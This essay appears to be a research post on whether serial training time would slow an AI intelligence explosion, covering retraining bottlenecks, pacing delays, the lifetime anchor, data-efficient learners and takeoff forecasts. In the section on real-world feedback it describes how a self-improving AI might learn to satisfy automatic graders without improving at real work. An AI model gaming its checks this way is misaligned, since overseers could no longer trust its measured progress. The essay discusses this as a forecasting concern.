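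Forethought estimates that software could improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16 after AI automates the research, so a million-fold improvement is at the low end. The simulation treats AI labor as the only input to research. If a shortage of chips for experiments also slowed research, progress would be slower in every row, and training time would account for a smaller share of the total.

The developer could also start new runs before earlier ones finished, on chips that the earlier runs would leave idle. If a one-month run started every day, a new model would be ready every day, and the best available model would always be based on month-old methods. In the simulation, the best model's methods are up to two months old by the time it is replaced.

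### Ways to make progress without retraining

Developers can also improve AI without training a new model from scratch, as in Davidson's simulation without retraining. The note gives better prompts, better tools and cheaper inference (running a finished model) as examples of improvements that could take effect almost immediately.

**Faster inference** lets the same chips run more copies of a model, or run each copy faster. More copies can test more ideas, but each is no more capable than before. Their experiments also need computing power, so the benefit shrinks if experiments already limit research.

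**Post-training** can make a model more capable without repeating its pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could probably build smarter ones, even if developers agreed not to pretrain better models. But Larsen and colleagues are unsure how much post-training can improve a model before a better pretrained one is needed.

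Eth and Davidson observed in 2025 that post-training was getting longer and more important for developing capabilities, though it was still much shorter than pretraining. Reinforcement learning can take few updates (Li and colleagues' run took 15), but long tasks would make each update slower.

**Updating an existing model** preserves what earlier training achieved, as in Davidson's simulation with continuous retraining. This works best when the new methods are compatible with the old model. A better optimizer or dataset can improve the next stage of training, but the old parameters may not be usable in a new architecture. Even a compatible method makes only future training more efficient, not the training already done.

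These alternatives could sustain an explosion for a while, and Eth and Davidson expect a training bottleneck would give researchers strong reasons to look for more. If pretraining improvements accumulated in the meantime, a single new run could use all of them at once. Larsen and colleagues raise this as a drawback of limiting pretraining, because a company that resumed pretraining could quickly return close to its original trend.

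### What delaying one training run would achieve

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a real delay of this kind. The company put off pretraining its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

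The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a far smaller effect on AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the group's model. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The result is consistent with Amodei's remark, because a six-week delay can change which company is ahead without much changing when the technology arrives.

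The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's researchers still have their current models, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they discover before then. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, six weeks of research makes that run about 30% more efficient.

The structure of the group's model probably makes the effect smaller still. It measures capability by effective compute:

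effective compute = training computation to date × software efficiency

Pausing pretraining for six weeks slows the growth of accumulated training computation but doesn't affect software efficiency. Suppose accumulated training computation normally grows fivefold a year. A six-week pause then loses computation equal to about 20% of the total at the start of the pause. A year later, the total is almost five times as large, so the loss is only about 4% of it. If software efficiency is also growing tenfold a year, effective compute makes up that 4% in about four days. Faster progress would shorten the delay further, so this formula should give a median delay of about two to three days.

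The formula also applies each new algorithm to all past training, as if already trained models improved automatically. A developer would have to retrain or update a model to get that benefit. If the estimate relies on this formula, it leaves out most of the retraining bottleneck, so it is weak evidence that training time doesn't matter.

The group's estimates for waiting periods are more useful for judging the effect of a serial training requirement. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. A wait after every training run affects the feedback loop much as a longer training run would, because in both cases research has to continue with an older model.

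Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For waits of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest takeoff model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

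These delays are much longer than two or three days because the wait applies to every new model. They are still only two to three times as long as the wait. Gould and Bostock attribute this to researchers continuing to use the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

By this comparison, adding five days of unavoidable serial training to every generation would delay superintelligence by around two weeks. Adding several months per generation would cause a much longer delay, but training would take that long only if it needed tens of millions of serial steps at half a second each.

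## Takeoff forecasts for AI that learns as efficiently as people

Training runs of a few months would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. An AI that had to learn as a person does, one experience after another, might need a much longer run. Forecasters have roughly estimated how much computation a human lifetime of learning would take.

### The lifetime anchor

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a draft report on when AI might become powerful enough to transform the world. She estimated the computation needed to train such a system from six biological comparisons, or anchors. One of them, as Epoch AI explains in a summary, is the computation a human brain performs while maturing into an adult. Cotra put the brain's speed at about 10^15 FLOP per second and the time at 30 years, or roughly a billion seconds:

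10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This is the lifetime anchor. In 2019 that much computation cost about $10 million, which Cotra thought was implausibly low because several companies could have afforded it and none had built a transformative AI. She also noted that many neural networks already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She multiplied the amount of computation by about 1,000 because computers are less efficient than brains, and gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

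Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, answers that companies could not have used an algorithm that nobody had discovered. Byrnes supposes that the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different from deep learning and that researchers will eventually work it out. An AI that used it should need about as much data as a person. Byrnes also expects the computation to take well under 10^24 FLOP, because running an algorithm directly takes much less work than simulating the neurons that carry it out.

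GPT-6 Astra's training took about a thousand times as much computation as the lifetime anchor, roughly equal to Cotra's adjusted figure. If the anchor is even approximately right, developers have enough computation for a human-like learner and lack only the algorithm. Cotra's overall forecast centered on the 2050s, a date that no longer seems plausible according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

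### Thirty years of experience at higher speed

Byrnes converts the anchor into wall-clock time using AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which trained for 14 days and used 10^23 FLOP. Ten times as much computation at the same rate would take 140 days, and the learner would experience about 80 seconds of subjective time per real second.

Byrnes points out that this works only if the brain-like algorithm can run in parallel as well as AlphaStar's training did. AlphaStar played many games at once, which a learner with a single stream of experience cannot do. But developers can divide the computation for each moment of that stream among many chips, so that the learner gets through the stream faster.

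| Speed compared with a person | Time for 30 years of experience | H100 chips needed | Time per update, at ten per subjective second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 3 | 100 ms |
| 10 | 3 years | 25 | 10 ms |
| 80 | 4.5 months | 200 | 1.25 ms |
| 100 | 3.6 months | 250 | 1 ms |

The chip counts are based on Cotra's estimate for the brain and the 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second that each H100 reached in Llama 3's training. A few hundred chips are a tiny share of a large data center, so communication between chips is more likely to limit the speed than the number of chips. In one published comparison from 2015, the best supercomputers could not move data between processors quite fast enough to simulate a brain in real time. Byrnes argues that this comparison counts nearly every signal as a message between chips. If each of 400 chips simulated its own small cube of brain, most signals would stay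 on one chip, and the traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower. That would allow the simulation to run at more than 100 times human speed, though Byrnes warns that the estimate is very rough.

The last column of the table may be a tighter constraint. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that latency limits a 100-layer model to at least 3.6 milliseconds per step. If the model updated ten times per subjective second, it could learn at most 28 times as fast as a person, so 30 years of experience would take at least 13 months. One update per subjective second would cut that to 39 days. With Epoch AI's much longer estimate of latency between servers, 30 years of experience would take 12 years at ten updates per subjective second, or 14 months at one. The length of a serial lifetime therefore depends heavily on how often the learner has to update, which is unknown because nobody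 has found the algorithm yet.

Thirty years of experience may also be more than enough. Byrnes notes that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults and did not spend every minute of their childhoods learning efficiently. Cutting that to fifteen years would halve every time in the table. Developers might need only one or two full-length runs, because they could choose most settings in smaller experiments.

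In Byrnes's worst case, an AI could learn only by controlling a physical robot and talking with people for tens of thousands of hours, and parallel copies could not share the work. Faster chips would not help, and 20,000 hours would take 2.3 years even if the robot never stopped. Byrnes thinks this case is very unlikely, because books, videos and virtual environments can supply most of the experience at high speed, with a little real-world practice at the end. Overall, Byrnes gives a probability of more than 25% that training time would delay transformative AI by less than five years.

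### Davidson's argument about data

Byrnes assumed that people would discover the efficient algorithm, whereas Davidson expects AI to discover it (*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought, 2026).

He concedes that today's methods would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. But he expects AI systems to automate AI research first and set off a software intelligence explosion inside a data center. The resulting superhuman researchers would invent a learner that needs no more data than a person does. Companies would collect data on the rest of the economy only after that.

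That last stage could be quick. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Skills specific to one position would take longer to learn, because an AI would have to shadow the person who holds it. Davidson expects many companies to share even data that gives them an advantage over competitors, under deals in which the AI trained on their data works only for them. He guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

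The argument depends on whether a learner developed on digital tasks would also work in a hospital or a factory. Davidson distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. The AlphaZero algorithm can master either chess or Go, even though a network trained on chess cannot play Go. The human learning algorithm evolved among hunters but also works for physics. AI researchers could develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, test it on unfamiliar games and accounting software, and keep the versions that transfer best.

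Davidson accepts that a shortage of data would slow the explosion itself. The first AI systems to match human researchers would still learn inefficiently and would rely on millions of human-written pages about current methods. If they invented a replacement for the transformer, they would have to write the equivalent pages about it themselves. They would also run out of human experts whose work was good enough to learn from. He would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. He expects progress to accelerate regardless, because each new generation would face about the same problems.

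The least certain step is inventing the learner. Humans show that such efficiency is possible, but Davidson is unsure whether an AI trained from scratch will match it. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, says the outcome depends on how far current methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip. If they are already close, even a million automated researchers would find little to improve.

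### If the efficient learner has to train serially

A serial training requirement would not delay the start of Davidson's explosion, because the AI systems that searched for the new learner would have been trained with ordinary parallel methods. Developers could keep using those systems until the new learner was ready.

A need for long serial training runs would slow the search for sample-efficient algorithms. Researchers could test thousands of candidates in parallel, but they would have to wait for the results before designing the next round. If a full test took 30 subjective years, three rounds would take 11 months at 100 times human speed and nine years at 10 times. Testing only a candidate's first subjective year would take less than four days at the higher speed and about five weeks at the lower one, but could miss weaknesses that appear later.

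A need for serial training would also limit how much use one learner could make of Davidson's recordings. Going through 333 years of experience in sequence would take 3.3 years at 100 times human speed and 33 years at 10 times.

But a learner as efficient as a person would not need all of that. Developers could train one general model, copy it, and give each copy the recordings for a different job. At 10 times human speed, a copy could study a year of one person's work in about five weeks, and a thousand copies could study a thousand jobs in the same time. Developers would not have to merge what the copies learned, since each copy would do only its own job. Human schooling cannot be copied this way, so every new doctor has to start from the beginning.

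Most of the delay would therefore come from the general model's own training. If that training started only when the explosion ended, Davidson's estimate of one year would become about 16 months at 100 times human speed, or four years at 10 times. Companies could collect the recordings in the meantime, so the delay might be a little shorter.

Two of Davidson's four routes to data efficiency might avoid long serial training. One is better in-context learning, which needs no parameter updates. The other is synthetic data, which an AI could produce from a small amount of real experience and study in large batches. The remaining two routes, better algorithms for training from scratch and entirely new paradigms, could each produce a learner that trains serially. AI researchers with a choice of designs would have a strong reason to prefer one that trains quickly.

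### Feedback from the real world

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy research group GovAI, thinks Davidson's sequence is impossible for a different reason. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that nobody gets good at solving problems without a supply of them to practice on, and that most of them can come only from slow interaction with the real world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In Reed's view, an AI that improved itself inside a data center would get better at tests without getting better at the work the tests represent.

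Even a sample-efficient learner cannot learn from data that does not exist. The internet is full of code, but for most other work it contains advice and commentary, with few records of people doing the work. Reed compares learning from such material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Simulations cannot supply the missing data either, because customers and voters reveal what they want only through their behavior, so an isolated AI cannot know it in advance.

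Davidson's recordings are a partial answer because they would create the missing data, but Reed doubts that they would work quickly. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026, he imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining the job aloud. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, that their first attempt to use them would fail, and that such delays would lengthen takeoff by several years.

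Reed also questions whether isolated AI researchers could tell a good continual learner from a bad one without testing them on varied real problems. This is his strongest point against Davidson, because on one popular coding benchmark, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Davidson's plan to test algorithms on very different digital tasks would catch a learner that had specialized, but not one that had learned to satisfy automatic graders in general. A few real tasks might catch that learner too, and Davidson expects the researchers to have some.

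A court case or an election takes months to produce a result, even if the AI could learn from that result in a second. More copies can take on more cases at once, but no result arrives sooner. These delays don't depend on batch size or the number of updates. Transformer found that both sides accept delays of this kind. Learning which drugs slow human aging, for example, might take 60 years.

The two sides disagree about how much real experience an AI needs before it becomes broadly capable. Those who think it needs little say AI could start to transform the world within months of automating its own research. The skeptics' estimates range from five years to more than 20. Serial training at 100 times human speed would add a few months to either estimate, which would lengthen the shorter one by a much larger proportion.

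### Copies that pool what they learn

Patel has long expected AI to get much of its experience on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) imagines billions of human-like AIs that can "copy and merge all their learnings". Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, suggested to him that specialized agents could go out to work and bring back what they learned for a central model to absorb in batches.

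Patel describes how this might work in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Current reinforcement learning depends on many copies of an AI attempting the same task, which is easy with software but impossible with a new business or a political campaign. An AI has to learn tasks like these from very few attempts, so Patel regards data efficiency and continual learning as closely connected problems.

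Patel prefers on-policy self-distillation as a way to keep what a model learns in context after a session ends. The teacher is the model with everything it saw during a week of work still in its context, and the student is the same model without that context. The student attempts the task, and training adjusts its parameters to bring its prediction for each token closer to the teacher's. Nobody has to score the result, and the student gets feedback on every token instead of one reward at the end.

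In Patel's sketch of late 2027, an AI works beside a user for a week, the user approves the result, and the base model absorbs the lessons. Learning would be sequential within each session, but sessions with different users would run at the same time. Training on their lessons could also use large batches, unless the lessons interfered with each other. Patel worries instead that one user's session provides too little data, because parameter updates are still so inefficient. Successful online learning systems have so far learned the same thing from huge numbers of users. The coding assistant Cursor, for example, improves its suggestions using more than 400 million requests a day.

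Patel does not expect the first company to achieve pooling to gain a runaway lead. He thinks early versions will work poorly and competitors will soon copy them. Returns would also diminish, since the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work and the next thousand would learn less. He would not be surprised if the returns followed a power law. For example, if the remaining errors were proportional to the number of copies raised to the power −0.1, going from a thousand copies to a million would only halve them.

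### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

In December 2025 Patel found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover the algorithm for human-level AI. He has since changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. By 2030 he expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

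His main reason is how quickly AI improved at mathematics, from failing high school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks AI research is similar, because researchers can check whether a new method lowers the loss or produces a better model, and they rarely need new theory. He also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

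In the first half of this forecast, Patel expects current models to automate AI research even though he still thinks they learn poorly. The second half depends on better learning, which he expects the automated researchers to produce. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel suggests measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, which would give those researchers a checkable target for data efficiency.

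In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that evidence of faster AI research does not show that superhuman researchers would soon lead to AI that is better than experts at everything. People with longer timelines usually expect data collection in other fields to delay that step. A long serial training run would delay it too. If AI matched the best researchers in 2028 and the efficient learner then took three years to train, Patel's date of 2030 would be too early, but a four-month run would leave plenty of time.

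Two weeks after his essay, Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study of data movement limits and is now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil himself said "10-20%" over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

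Erdil attributes the difference to how much each of them believes in a software intelligence explosion, in which both chips and real data stay roughly fixed. He thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that the feedback loop would continue for many orders of magnitude. Data contributes to this doubt only as one of the resources that would stay fixed. His forecast does not assume that efficient learning is impossible or must be serial, and a three-year training run would make little difference to a median of 2040.

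Kokotajlo's forecast relies more directly on data efficiency. He expects data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research is automated, and he expects superintelligence in 2027. A four-month serial training run would take up a third of that year, and a three-year run would rule out that date if superintelligence required the more data-efficient learner.

### Four cases

How serial training would affect takeoff depends on whether one model's training can run in parallel and whether copies can merge what they have learned. The table shows the delay after the discovery of a human-like learning algorithm. The serial cases assume 30 years of experience at 10 to 100 times human speed. The parallel cases assume runs like the five-day example on 2,800 chips, with some allowance for larger models.

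| Case | Delay before the first capable system | Pace afterward | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel training, copies merge | Days to weeks | Fastest, because every copy soon gains what any copy learns | Short runs on many chips, then one model that improves at many jobs at once |
| Parallel training, copies cannot merge | Days to weeks | Nearly as fast where developers can collect records of the copies' work and retrain on them | Many specialized versions, and frequent new models trained on pooled records |
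| Serial training, copies merge | About 4 months to 3 years | Fast until developers need a new design, which takes another long run | A long run on few chips, then mass copying and steady improvement across jobs |
| Serial training, copies cannot merge | About 4 months to 3 years | A jump when copying begins, then slower progress as each copy learns alone | The same long run, then large numbers of specialists whose skills stay separate |

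Merging matters less when training is parallel, because a central model can learn from the copies' records even if nobody can combine their parameters. Merging would still matter for experience that companies refuse to share. When training is serial, a central model would fall far behind thousands of working copies, and merging would be the only way to combine their knowledge quickly. If merging also worked early in training, it could shorten the first run, as Byrnes expected. The third case therefore assumes that copies can merge only after a shared education.

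Serial training could delay capable AI but make its arrival more abrupt. The run would occupy a few hundred chips, and the developer could use the rest of its chips to run copies of the model as soon as training finished. Cotra estimates that a million H100s could run about 400,000 copies at human speed. Outsiders might see little change for three years, then hundreds of thousands of AI workers within days.

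A developer would probably release versions of the model before training finished. A model that had completed 15 of its 30 subjective years might already be useful, and copies of it could start work while the original continued training. Each new release would then be more mature than the last, but extra chips could not speed up this progress.
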